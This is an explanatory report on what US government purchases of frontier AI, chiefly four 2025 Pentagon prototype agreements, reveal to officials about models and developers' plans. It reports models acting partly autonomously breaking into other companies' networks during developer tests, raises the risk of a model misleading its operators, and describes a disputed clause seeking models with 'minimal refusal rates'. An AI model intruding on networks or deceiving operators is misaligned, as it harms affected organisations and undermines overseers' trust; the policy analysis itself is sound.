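# What US Government Purchases of Frontier AI Reveal to Officials About Models and Development Plans

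## What the government stopped asking AI developers for, and what it began to buy

The United States government is a customer of the companies that build frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the best capability of their time. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, soon followed with deals open to the whole government. What federal officials learn about models and their developers as customers now matters more, because six months before the Pentagon awards the government ended developers' legal duties to report what they were training, and no federal rule has replaced those duties.

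### How a model gets from plan to release

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier models as the most capable of the foundation models. In its definition, foundation models take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can serve many applications. A model consists of weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, and whoever holds the weights can run the model.

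The developer first decides how large a model to train, on what data and with how much computing power. It has to secure chips, a data centre and electricity well in advance, so it plans a model long before the model exists. It then starts the training run, the computation that produces the model. The first and usually longest part is pre-training, which may take months. Software feeds the model an enormous amount of text and other data in batches, adjusting the weights after each batch so that the model gets a little better at predicting the data. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse some requests, often using people's ratings of its answers.

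Developers test a model during training and afterwards. They measure what it can do and run red-team tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave or help with something dangerous. Some of the results later appear in a model card, a document describing the model's abilities, tests and limits. Meanwhile, the company's own staff may already be using the model to write code and run experiments to develop its successor. A developer can keep a model in-house for months before selling it, or never sell it.

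At release, customers can normally use the model but do not get the weights, which stay on servers controlled by the developer or a cloud company. By then the developer has chosen the data, spent the computing power and decided which test results were good enough. A thief could have copied the weights at any time since training. If the model can help someone attack a computer network, it could already do so when only staff had access, perhaps without the safeguards later added for the public. Customers learn little of this history when they buy the product. Bommasani and colleagues find "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry, including data acquisition, safety and security practices, and testing before deployment.

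### The reporting duties of 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from AI developers under the Defense Production Act (Federal Register, 2023). The Act, a 1950 law, lets the president direct parts of industry for national defence. It also lets the president demand information by regulation or subpoena, inspect premises and take sworn testimony.

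The duty applied to any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of weights, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Because that definition leaves room for argument, the order also applied the duty to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (elementary calculations such as additions or multiplications), until Commerce set its own technical conditions. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

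Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's existence, location and computing power, even if they trained nothing themselves. A cluster qualified if it had fast enough internal networking and a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, training a model that only just met the reporting threshold for models would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so it would take several weeks.

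Developers had to report their ongoing and planned training, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. They had to say who owned the weights, who held them, and what physical and computer security protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and what they had done in response. Until the government's standards institute, NIST, issued guidance on such tests, these reports had to include the results of any tests developers had run for four dangers: making biological weapons easier to obtain, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 required only reports and gave Commerce no power to approve a training run or hold back a release.

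The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls and studies defence industries, began with a mandatory survey. It sent the survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September the bureau proposed replacing this one-off survey with a permanent reporting requirement. Its *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls the survey a pilot.

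The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would require a company to notify the bureau each quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any large cluster, that it had under way or planned within six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete any answer the bureau found incomplete, and seven days to clarify an answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop notifying the bureau.

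The six months' notice would have told officials about models well before their release. In a notification due on 15 April, a company would list everything it planned up to 15 October. Suppose a training run started in September and lasted four months, and the developer then spent three months on further work and testing before releasing the model the following April. The bureau would hear of the model about a year before any customer could use it.

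Few companies would have had to report under the rule. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds, and that the one for models was above "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule was aimed at the next generation. In its legal justification, the bureau already treated the government as a user of AI. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were building AI into their products, so the government had to know whether American companies would supply suitable models, whether those models were reliable enough for work in which accidents can kill people, and whether attackers could disable or manipulate them. The bureau also wanted warning of what adversaries might do with the same technology.

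Commerce did receive some information before the order ended. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reports that by October 2024 developers had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed, but it doesn't give the number of companies or models. It is unclear which models the test results came from, since the bureau itself thought that hardly any model in use had crossed the threshold. The developers' answers are confidential because the Defense Production Act forbids publishing them unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. At a July 2024 hearing, Thea Kendler, then the assistant secretary responsible, described the bureau's surveys under the Act as "highly confidential and bespoke" (Senate Banking Committee, *Advancing National Security Through Export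 Controls*, 2026).

The quarterly reports never began. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, as one of 78 revocations in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The rulemaking and the duty to submit safety-test results halted that day, according to *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) directed officials to review all agency actions under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered American "AI dominance". The Defense Production Act remained in force, but Kendler had told the senators that Commerce's power under the act to study industries would expire on 30 September 2025 unless Congress renewed it.

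Commerce thus had answers from one survey, plus any updates companies sent during 2024, and later models have long since overtaken the plans those answers described. It may have had no information on how developers used their own unreleased models. Neither the order nor the proposed rule listed such use among the things to report, though the bureau could have asked about it under the rule's catch-all heading for safety and national security. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, brought back a form of early government review, but it is voluntary and does not require licensing or preclearance, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains.

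### Six questions an official would ask

The value of any source of information about frontier AI, whether a mandatory report or a purchase, depends on which of these questions it helps answer.

1. **What can the released model do?** An agency needs to know this to plan its own work, and to judge what an adversary could do with the same product.
2. **How does it fail?** Officials who rely on a model for serious work have to know beforehand when it makes errors, misleads its users or ignores instructions.
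3. **What is coming next?** Defences, budgets and laws take months or years to prepare, so news of a new ability is most useful before the model that has it is on sale.
4. **What are developers training now, and with how much computing power?** Computing power gives a rough early indication of how capable a model will be, and a run already under way is firmer evidence than a company's forecast.
5. **How well do they protect the weights?** A foreign government that steals the weights can run the model without any of the developer's restrictions.
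6. **How do they use unreleased models themselves?** Internal use can speed up a company's research, or cause harm, before anyone outside knows that the model exists.

The duties under Executive Order 14110 mainly concerned future models, current training and the security of weights. Officials would have learned about models' abilities and failures only in the areas that red-team tests covered. A purchaser, by contrast, can try out a finished product, but it learns about the developer's plans, security and internal use only if the developer volunteers the information or the contract requires it.

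### How the government buys technology

A contract's requirements depend a good deal on its type. Agencies buy most goods and services under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which sets out procedures for competition, standard clauses and a process for disputes. When an agency buys a commercial product under the FAR, it largely accepts the seller's usual terms, apart from clauses that federal law requires. A software subscription bought on such terms gives the agency the product and its documentation, but seldom much information about how the company made the product or what it will make next.

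An other transaction agreement is a contract for research or prototypes that is exempt from most of those rules. Congress allowed such agreements partly to attract companies that would otherwise avoid government work and its paperwork. The two sides negotiate most of the terms, so the government can require a company to brief officials on future models, which no standard clause does. But if its negotiators leave out a requirement to share information, there may be no standard clause that supplies it.

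GSA maintains schedules for products that many agencies want. These are catalogues of approved suppliers with terms and prices that GSA has already negotiated, so an agency can order without writing a contract from scratch. OneGov, a GSA programme that began in 2025, seeks government-wide deals directly with technology companies instead of through resellers. An agency that orders under such a deal saves time and usually money, but it has to accept terms it didn't negotiate.

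Officials can also use a model without buying anything from its developer. The CDAO's July 2025 announcement describes an Army workspace, powered by the company Ask Sage, through which military commands and the Joint Staff could use many of the latest models. A staff officer might use a model there every day without ever dealing with its developer.

The $200 million announced for each of the Pentagon awards is a ceiling, the most the government may pay under the agreement. The obligation is the amount it has committed so far, and a company has less reason to answer awkward questions from a customer that has committed little.

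The main purchases, and the break that followed them, came within about a year:

- **June 2025:** The Pentagon signed the first of its four agreements, with OpenAI.
- **14 July 2025:** The CDAO announced the full set of awards, for work on AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and said that the Pentagon was also working with GSA to bring AI to the rest of the government.
- **August and September 2025:** GSA announced OneGov deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and then with xAI.
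- **Early 2026:** After a dispute over permitted uses of Anthropic's models, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security.

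## The four Pentagon agreements of 2025: legal form, money and tasks

The Pentagon gave all four companies the same kind of agreement, for the same sum and in almost the same words. The Department of Defense's award notices, *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) and *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), describe each one as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement". Each company is to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for national security problems in both warfighting and the department's office work. Under a fixed-amount agreement, the government pays agreed sums for agreed work instead of reimbursing costs, so it has little need to see the company's accounts.

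### What the law allows

The Pentagon signs prototype agreements under section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. Under that section, a prototype project can be a proof of concept, a business process, a demonstration that something is useful in operations, or "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". An office that tries a commercial model on its own paperwork may therefore be running a prototype project, even if the developer builds nothing new for it.

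An agreement must also meet one of four conditions:

- a nontraditional defence contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part;
- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- the agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

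The Pentagon recorded all four AI agreements as having significant participation by nontraditional contractors. Broadly, a nontraditional contractor is a company that has done no defence work in the past year under the full federal cost accounting standards. The definition doesn't depend on size, so a company as large as Google can qualify.

Most of the FAR and many of the procurement laws behind it then don't apply. The companies don't have to follow the cost accounting standards or submit a plan for using small subcontractors. The standard clauses on patents, data rights and disputes apply only if the parties write them in. But the Pentagon must still use competition "to the maximum extent practicable", federal rules on procurement ethics apply, and agreements above $5 million normally need a clause giving Congress's auditors access to records.

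For an official who wants to know about AI models, the freedom to negotiate matters much more than the missing accounting rules. Those rules require a contractor to disclose what it spends on government work, but they don't require a developer to mention its next training run.

For a project expected to cost between $100 million and $500 million, the law requires the head of the contracting office to determine in writing that using this authority is essential to the project's success. The department's senior procurement executive made that decision until Congress amended the section in December 2024. Above $500 million, the Pentagon must also notify the congressional defence committees at least 30 days in advance. At $200 million each, the four agreements fall below this notification threshold, though a single $800 million agreement would have exceeded it. The CDAO, the office that wanted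 the models, made the awards under its own acquisition authority.

### From prototype to production

A prototype agreement can lead to a much larger purchase without a new competition. The U.S. Code allows this if the Pentagon chose the participants competitively and they successfully completed the prototype, but it does not define success. The follow-on contract can cover producing, maintaining or otherwise using the results across the department. If the Pentagon expects the contract to cost more than $100 million, a senior official must find that using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives and tell the defence committees.

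A prototype agreement can lead to a production contract without competition. On the day it announced OpenAI's award, the Department of Defense announced a contract worth up to $96 million for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton to install and maintain wireless networks for civilian mariners. The Navy held no competition, citing the exception for production that follows a prototype agreement.

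An OpenAI spokesperson also told the trade publication DefenseScoop that the company's project was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement" (*Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for 'frontier AI' projects*). The Pentagon may write such an agreement under the prototype authority or under ordinary procurement law. Any duty in the prototype agreement to brief officials would therefore not carry over automatically, and the Pentagon would have to negotiate it again when it already depended on the product.

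### The company behind xAI's award

The July award notice lists three new awards, to Anthropic, Google Public Sector and AIQ Phase LLC, of San Francisco. It does not name xAI, but xAI almost certainly contracted through AIQ Phase, because the CDAO announced exactly three new awards that day, to Anthropic, Google and xAI. xAI announced its own $200 million contract on the same Monday, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025).

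AIQ Phase also has little visible history of its own. HigherGov's *AIQ Phase*, a profile in a commercial federal contracts database, describes a Wyoming company founded in May 2024 that registered for federal awards on 1 July 2025, two weeks before the announcement. An anonymous online dossier, Ithildin's *xAI*, places its registered address at an xAI office in Palo Alto. That would be direct evidence of a link to xAI, but the dossier wrongly places a November 2025 registration step before the July award. The match between the announcement and the notice is stronger evidence. xAI has since become part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, so the company name in the notice matches neither the developer's name nor its current owner's.

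### One per cent of the announced money

At signing, the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to each company, almost exactly 1% of the $200 million ceiling. The total across the four agreements was $7,999,992, compared with the $800 million in the headlines. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* noted at the time that the Pentagon would spend the full amount only if it exercised every option on all four agreements.

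HigherGov also republishes the federal award data for each agreement under the agreement's number: *HQ08832590012* for OpenAI, *HQ08832590013* for Google, *HQ08832590014* for Anthropic and *HQ08832590015* for AIQ Phase.

| Company | Start | End date on record | Total obligated | Record last changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 June 2025 | 15 June 2027 | $1,999,999 | 31 March 2026 |
| Google | 15 July 2025 | 14 July 2027 | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 |
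| Anthropic | 15 July 2025 | 14 July 2027 | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 |
| xAI (AIQ Phase) | 15 July 2025 | 14 July 2027 | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 |

All four notices listed July 2026 as the estimated completion date, but Anthropic described its agreement from the start as lasting two years, and the award data show the same term. OpenAI's agreement originally ran to June 2026, and the Pentagon later extended it by a year.

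Of the four records, only OpenAI's has a later figure, which shows that the Pentagon added one dollar to its commitment in the nine months after signing. The record lists the agreement's full potential value as $1,999,999, and the $200 million appears only in the text copied from the announcement. The Pentagon had apparently not recorded any priced option for further work by the end of March 2026. These data contain mistakes, however. The same record places the work in Las Vegas, although its description puts most of it in the Washington area. Money may also have reached OpenAI by other routes. US Cyber Command signed a separate one-year agreement with the company in October 2025 for "AI platform training" and committed the entire $3.5 million at once, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. That is more than the CDAO had committed under the better-known agreement.

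Such sums give the Pentagon little financial leverage over the developers. OpenAI reported annualised revenue of $10 billion in June 2025, as Breaking Defense noted, and had raised $40 billion from investors that March. At that rate it earned $2 million in less than two hours. Even the full $200 million, spread over two years, would have added only about 1% a year to its revenue. The Congressional Research Service (2026) similarly found that losing its federal business might not significantly affect Anthropic's finances. The public spending website listed only one government contract with the company, an $18,960 award from the State Department.

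The companies had other reasons to sign. OpenAI and xAI used their awards to launch business units for government customers, and production contracts could be worth far more than the prototypes, so the Pentagon's influence came mostly from work it might buy later. It could also make its four suppliers compete, although they weren't fully interchangeable. During the dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, an official conceded that Claude, the company's model, would be hard for the military to replace quickly because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government applications, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

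If a developer gives an evasive briefing about its next model, the Pentagon has little money to withhold. It can threaten to buy elsewhere, but switching would somewhat disrupt its own operations. A developer that hopes for a large production contract has reason to be helpful, but also to make its future models sound impressive.

### What the companies agreed to do

The companies signed before anyone had settled on specific uses. OpenAI's spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the purpose was to "scope" and prototype possible uses, and that their forms were "yet to be determined". A CDAO official said only that the company would build "agentic workflows", meaning AI systems for multi-step tasks. OpenAI's examples were mainly administrative, such as improving health care for service members and their families and making data on military programmes easier to examine, but they also included cyber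 defence.

The range of possible uses was much wider. In 2024 the CDAO published a list of uses for its new AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a unit for getting AI into service quickly. The list included command and control, operational planning, weapons development, autonomous systems and intelligence, as well as finance, personnel and legal work.

The contract papers are more specific. The news site The Intercept obtained them through a lawsuit and described them in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. According to its account, all four companies agreed to:

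- build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making";
- provide access to their best language models;
- exchange information with the Pentagon and comment on its plans for adopting AI;
- give presentations at technical meetings and train military staff;
- send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined situation;
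- help forecast the risks of coming models and think up threats.

OpenAI's papers also include a task called "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". Mission models are versions of OpenAI's models for national security work. Google was to lead several seminars on the responsible use of AI.

Only the first two items and OpenAI's work on mission models resemble an ordinary technology purchase. Through the others, the Pentagon is buying the developers' knowledge, including their views on what is coming next. None of the wording that The Intercept quotes requires a company to report its current training runs, the computing power they use, how it protects its weights or what it does with unreleased models. The redacted passages could contain such requirements, but a buyer that mainly wanted help adopting AI had no obvious reason to ask for them.

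### The changes of early 2026

The original agreements covered prototypes. In early 2026 the Pentagon set out to extend them so it could use the models across its classified networks, and this changed the work and the conditions of use.

OpenAI's agreement is the best documented. On 6 February 2026, the company and the government signed a page accepting an expanded version, numbered P00003. A further amendment, dated 27 February, allowed the military to use OpenAI's services on classified networks. OpenAI would also place engineers with military units under this amendment, including combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations in a region or field). The government redacted the amendment's entire section headed "System Oversight".

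The conditions of use also changed. In June 2025 OpenAI's spokesperson said that every use must comply with the company's usage policies, which "prohibit its use for the development or use of weapons". By late February OpenAI was instead defending three narrower limits on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The company maintains that the signed agreement contains these limits, but The Intercept argues that its wording still permits any use the government considers legal.

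Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed", and the company soon announced further wording that rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* includes this wording and describes a planned working group of AI developers, cloud companies and Pentagon officials, which OpenAI expected to discuss emerging AI capabilities.

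Google and xAI also reached agreements for classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. Later versions of the contracts list additional deliverables, but the government has redacted the descriptions. The Intercept had received only one classified-network contract, OpenAI's. It found no oversight section in the papers from Google and xAI, but their classified agreements might well contain one.

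OpenAI's award data showed no significant new money for this expansion by 31 March. The Pentagon may be paying for the classified work under another contract, or the payments may be recorded in entries the public cannot see.

### The lawsuit and the disputed page

Almost everything known about the wording of the agreements comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit brought by The Intercept. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group that wants the public to know how the military uses AI and under what limits, helped with the suit. The government released more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted on grounds of military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

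One of those pages has caused an unresolved dispute. In the released P00003 document, the section on OpenAI's deliverables defines mission models as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines to carry out, so a model that met this definition would rarely refuse military requests. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, took it to mean "little or no safeguards on the model being used", as quoted in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

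OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the clause is in effect. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the page appeared to be an early draft from the department, and that the company had rejected the wording and "never agreed" to it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said that the phrase did not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI. Bliss's denial is narrower, since it would be true even if an earlier, since-replaced version had contained the phrase.

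The government's handling of the page makes the denials harder to assess. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for final, signed documents and no drafts, and none of the released pages is marked as a draft. When The Intercept asked about the clause, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested that the document might be a draft, promised to explain how it had been released, and stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said that it "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

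The signature page of 6 February shows that OpenAI accepted a document called P00003, but both sides could have signed a corrected text under the same number, so the page does not settle which account is right. The amendment of 27 February keeps the heading about testing and refining mission models, but the government has blacked out everything beneath it. The Intercept, which discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, has not seen a final text that would prove either account. OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the wording, so the Pentagon did ask for a model that seldom refuses, but it is unknown whether it ever had a contractual right to one.

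Congress has also had trouble getting details. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Two months later Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in her *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had expanded AI on classified systems while providing "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics".

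## Briefings and risk forecasts that the Pentagon agreements require

Warren was asking about the 2026 classified-network deals. More is public about the 2025 agreements. The pages that The Intercept obtained contain the most direct evidence that the Pentagon meant to learn about future models as well as use current ones.

### What the companies agreed to tell the Pentagon

Each agreement contains an "information sharing" task. According to The Intercept, the companies promised briefings on how frontier models perform, on "current or likely future frontier AI applications", or on "projections of future trends in frontier AI maturation". Because the contracts themselves say "or", a company could satisfy a literal reading of the clause by presenting the test scores of a model that anyone can already buy. The full text may be stricter, for example by setting a number of briefings or a date for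 each.

Even a company that covered all of these subjects would have a lot of freedom over what to disclose. The published wording doesn't specify whose models the performance briefings must cover, or whether they include unreleased ones. Officials may learn little about the models themselves from case studies of applications, which concern what people do with them. The projections come closest to covering future development, but they concern frontier AI in general. A company could predict that models will handle longer tasks next year at a lower price, and support this with charts of public test results, without disclosing that its own next model had just finished training.

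The companies also agreed to advise the Pentagon. Google is to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI and AI", and all four are to comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting the technology, so that it "can be delivered and scaled to meet the warfighter's needs". Suppliers have an obvious interest when they advise a customer on how to use more of their product, but the advice can still reveal something about coming models. If the Pentagon showed a developer its plan to buy certain servers for a classified network, and the engineers replied that next year's models wouldn't fit on them, officials would learn something about the size of those models.

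Google must also give the Pentagon classified and unclassified briefings on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries". These would cover other people's conduct, so Google has less reason to make itself look good. Officials could learn from them what attackers manage to do with models already on the market, though not much about Google's own plans.

OpenAI made a similar public offer on the day it announced its Pentagon award, promising federal, state and local governments "insight into what's coming next" so that they could plan ahead and find new uses for its tools. Many large software companies show good customers this sort of product roadmap. A roadmap can be accurate and useful for planning, but it covers only what the company intends to sell, so it would probably leave out a model kept for the company's own researchers.

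### What the Pentagon tells the companies

The agreements also let the Pentagon give the developers test datasets for military uses, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. One stated purpose is "to inform development / release of technologies". When the CDAO announced the awards, it said it expected them to help the companies understand national security needs, but it did not mention any briefings or forecasts that the Pentagon would receive. Anthropic also expected to fine-tune prototypes (train existing models further) on Pentagon data.

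Officials could learn more from the test datasets than from the briefings. Suppose the Pentagon wrote 500 questions about ship maintenance records and gave them to a developer. The developer could run an unreleased model on them and report the score months before release, giving officials an early measure of the model's performance on work they care about. But a developer that has the questions can train on them, by accident or on purpose, and the score would then overstate the model's ability. The Pentagon could guard against this by withholding some questions and running them itself once it had the model. It has not disclosed whether it does so.

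Learning early what the Pentagon wants may be worth more to the companies than the small sums it has committed so far. This gives them a reason to attend briefings and speak openly, at least about products they hope to sell. They may still learn little about how the military uses their models. The Intercept recounts that when Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used the company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know. A developer without such knowledge is less able to predict how its next model will fail in military use.

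### Forecasting the risks of coming models

The contracts also schedule "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". Threat ideation means thinking up ways someone might misuse or attack a model. The stated reason is that the companies have "a clear vision of the next wave of frontier AI technological developments" and can therefore help the Pentagon understand and reduce the risks of "subsequent near-term frontier AI models or features" and "avoid strategic surprise".

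Strategic surprise is a development that catches a country unprepared and puts it at a serious disadvantage. A model that could break into well-defended networks would be a strategic surprise if it appeared before the defenders had repaired their software. With a few months' warning, the Pentagon could look for the weaknesses before the model appeared. None of the other published clauses addresses future developments as directly.

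A developer has much better evidence for a forecast than outsiders do, because its staff can test a partly trained model, compare the results with those of earlier models at the same stage, and estimate what the finished model will do. If its last model completed 20% of a set of simulated network attacks, and the next one already completes 45% halfway through training, a useful forecast would give both figures, describe the test, estimate the final score and name a likely release date. But the published wording doesn't call for test results, probabilities or dates, so a useless warning that future models may increase cyber risks would arguably count as risk forecasting too.

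Anthropic described its part of this work more narrowly than the contracts do, saying it planned to work with defence experts to "anticipate and mitigate potential adversarial uses of AI". That covers what an enemy might do with AI, while the contract wording also covers dangers from the developers' own products, such as a model that misleads its operators. Companies may well be more comfortable discussing enemies than dangers from their own models. Anthropic also advertised its "advanced risk forecasting capabilities", and the contracts refer to the developers' "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". The phrases are so similar that the Pentagon may simply have adopted the industry's own description of its skills.

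### Exercises and meetings

In a typical tabletop exercise, an organiser describes an invented crisis and adds complications as the participants explain what they would do. The exercise doesn't require anyone to run a model. It might begin with a foreign intelligence service using stolen weights to attack the military's payroll systems. Officers would decide what to shut down, and the developer's engineers would judge whether their model could carry out the attack.

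Working through a scenario can show officials where their plans fail and how a developer's engineers think without prepared slides, but it doesn't give them measurements. Whoever writes the scenario picks the subject, so if the Pentagon writes it, officials can raise matters that a company would leave out of a briefing, such as the theft of model weights or the misbehaviour of a model still in internal use. The scenarios and their writers' names are not public.

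The companies also agreed to give presentations at technical exchange meetings, which in defence contracting are working sessions between the two sides' specialists. The passage that The Intercept quotes from the contracts lists model performance and case studies among the topics, but not projections of future trends. The main advantage of these meetings is that officials can ask follow-up questions, such as how many attempts the model had at a test or whether the version that produced a score is the version on sale. Asking such questions takes expertise. An unnamed CDAO official told DefenseScoop in June 2025 that access to "top tier talent" from companies like OpenAI was critical, so the office may have been short of people with that expertise.

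### How a briefing differs from a report that officials can check

In a briefing, the company's staff choose which examples to give, when to raise a subject and how much detail to share. They would have had less choice in the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, because officials would have set the questions and deadlines. Written answers to fixed questions also leave a record. If a company reported in April that it planned no large training run before October, then released a model it must have trained in the summer, officials would know that the answer was wrong or the plans had changed. An engineer's remark in a meeting that nothing big was coming soon would give them little to compare with the release.

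Knowingly lying to federal officials about something material is a crime even in conversation, so a developer is unlikely to invent test results for a briefing. Keeping quiet about a subject that nobody has raised is much safer. Because the Pentagon pays fixed sums under the agreements, a company may earn its money by giving a briefing even if officials learn little from it. The agreements' published wording sets no standard for a good forecast.

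Here is how the agreed tasks compare with the six questions an official would ask:

| Question | Tasks that could help answer it | What a company could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| What can the released model do? | Performance briefings, case studies, technical exchange meetings | Poor results, and tests on military work |
| How does it fail? | Risk forecasts, tabletop exercises | Failures that only its own staff have observed |
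| What is coming next? | Risk forecasts, projections of trends | Release dates, early test scores and models it won't sell |
| What are developers training now, and with how much computing power? | None directly; a projection might touch on it | Any current training run, and its size |
| How well do they protect the weights? | None directly; an exercise might raise it | Its defences, and any past break-ins |
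| How do they use unreleased models themselves? | None directly; a case study might mention it | The existence of the models |

To get answers to the last three questions, officials would have to rely on a company's goodwill or on their own skill at asking. This also weakens the forecasts, because the computing power a developer is using today and the help its researchers get from its unreleased models are among the best clues to what it will have in a year. If a forecast omits them, officials have to accept its conclusion without seeing how the company reached it.

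Officials' strongest ways to press a reluctant developer come from outside these contracts. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has vowed to use executive powers, including export controls, against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The government could use those powers even against a company that hasn't signed a Pentagon agreement.

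### What the companies have delivered

No public record shows what any company told the Pentagon under these clauses, or even that a forecast took place. The released pages cover only the companies' duties, some of them redacted, and the government has published no slides, minutes or exercise reports. The companies may have given detailed and valuable warnings in classified sessions, or they may have given a few sales presentations.

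Michael is the official best placed to know. His office took control of the CDAO in August 2025, in what the Project for Media and National Security at George Washington University calls a major reshuffle of staff and organisation. The CDAO had signed the last three agreements only weeks earlier, so the briefings may have gone to different people from those who asked for them.

Michael's public remarks offer little evidence of a careful programme of forecasts. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’* (2026), he told a group of investors in February 2026 that the Pentagon had signed with all four companies "without a lot of specificity". The article mentions "months of exercises and experiments" since then, which could include the tabletop exercises, but it doesn't describe any. Michael talked about the next step, which was putting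 the models on Pentagon systems so that others could build on them.

A month later, Michael described how Anthropic had asked Palantir, a defence software company, whether American forces had used its AI when they captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in January. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to its access. Michael recalled wondering what would happen if the software went down or refused a request in the next such operation, and he raised this with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon's reliance on Anthropic came as a shock.

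This happened about six months into an agreement meant to prevent strategic surprise, but it is weak evidence that the forecasting task failed. That task concerned the risks of future models, whereas Michael was shocked by the Pentagon's dependence on a current one, which its staff could have worked out without Anthropic's help. But the companies had also agreed to present case studies of current applications, and a good one might have covered how much military work already relied on Claude and when the model would refuse. Either nobody gave that briefing or it didn't reach the people who needed it.

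Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Michael was describing a "good constructive process" with the developers and crediting "even Anthropic" with agreeing to it. The Pentagon had already left Anthropic out of its new deals, so he was probably not talking about briefings under the contracts. Anthropic was apparently still willing to cooperate on security without a current deal.

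### Whether developers should forecast their own risks

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute rejects the idea behind the forecasting task, telling The Intercept that a company reporting on the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest and that developers' forecasts so far contain little evidence. In Khlaaf's view, the forecasts focus on risks that suit the companies, such as "a purported AI arms race" and speculative threats to human existence. An arms race would suit them because it gives the government a reason to buy more AI and regulate it less.

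Khlaaf also doubts that the developers are competent to do the job. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that models acting partly on their own broke into other companies' networks during tests, and the developers evidently had not foreseen this. Khlaaf prefers independent assessment, and considers it a "subversion of democratic processes" to let AI companies settle questions of risk on which lives depend.

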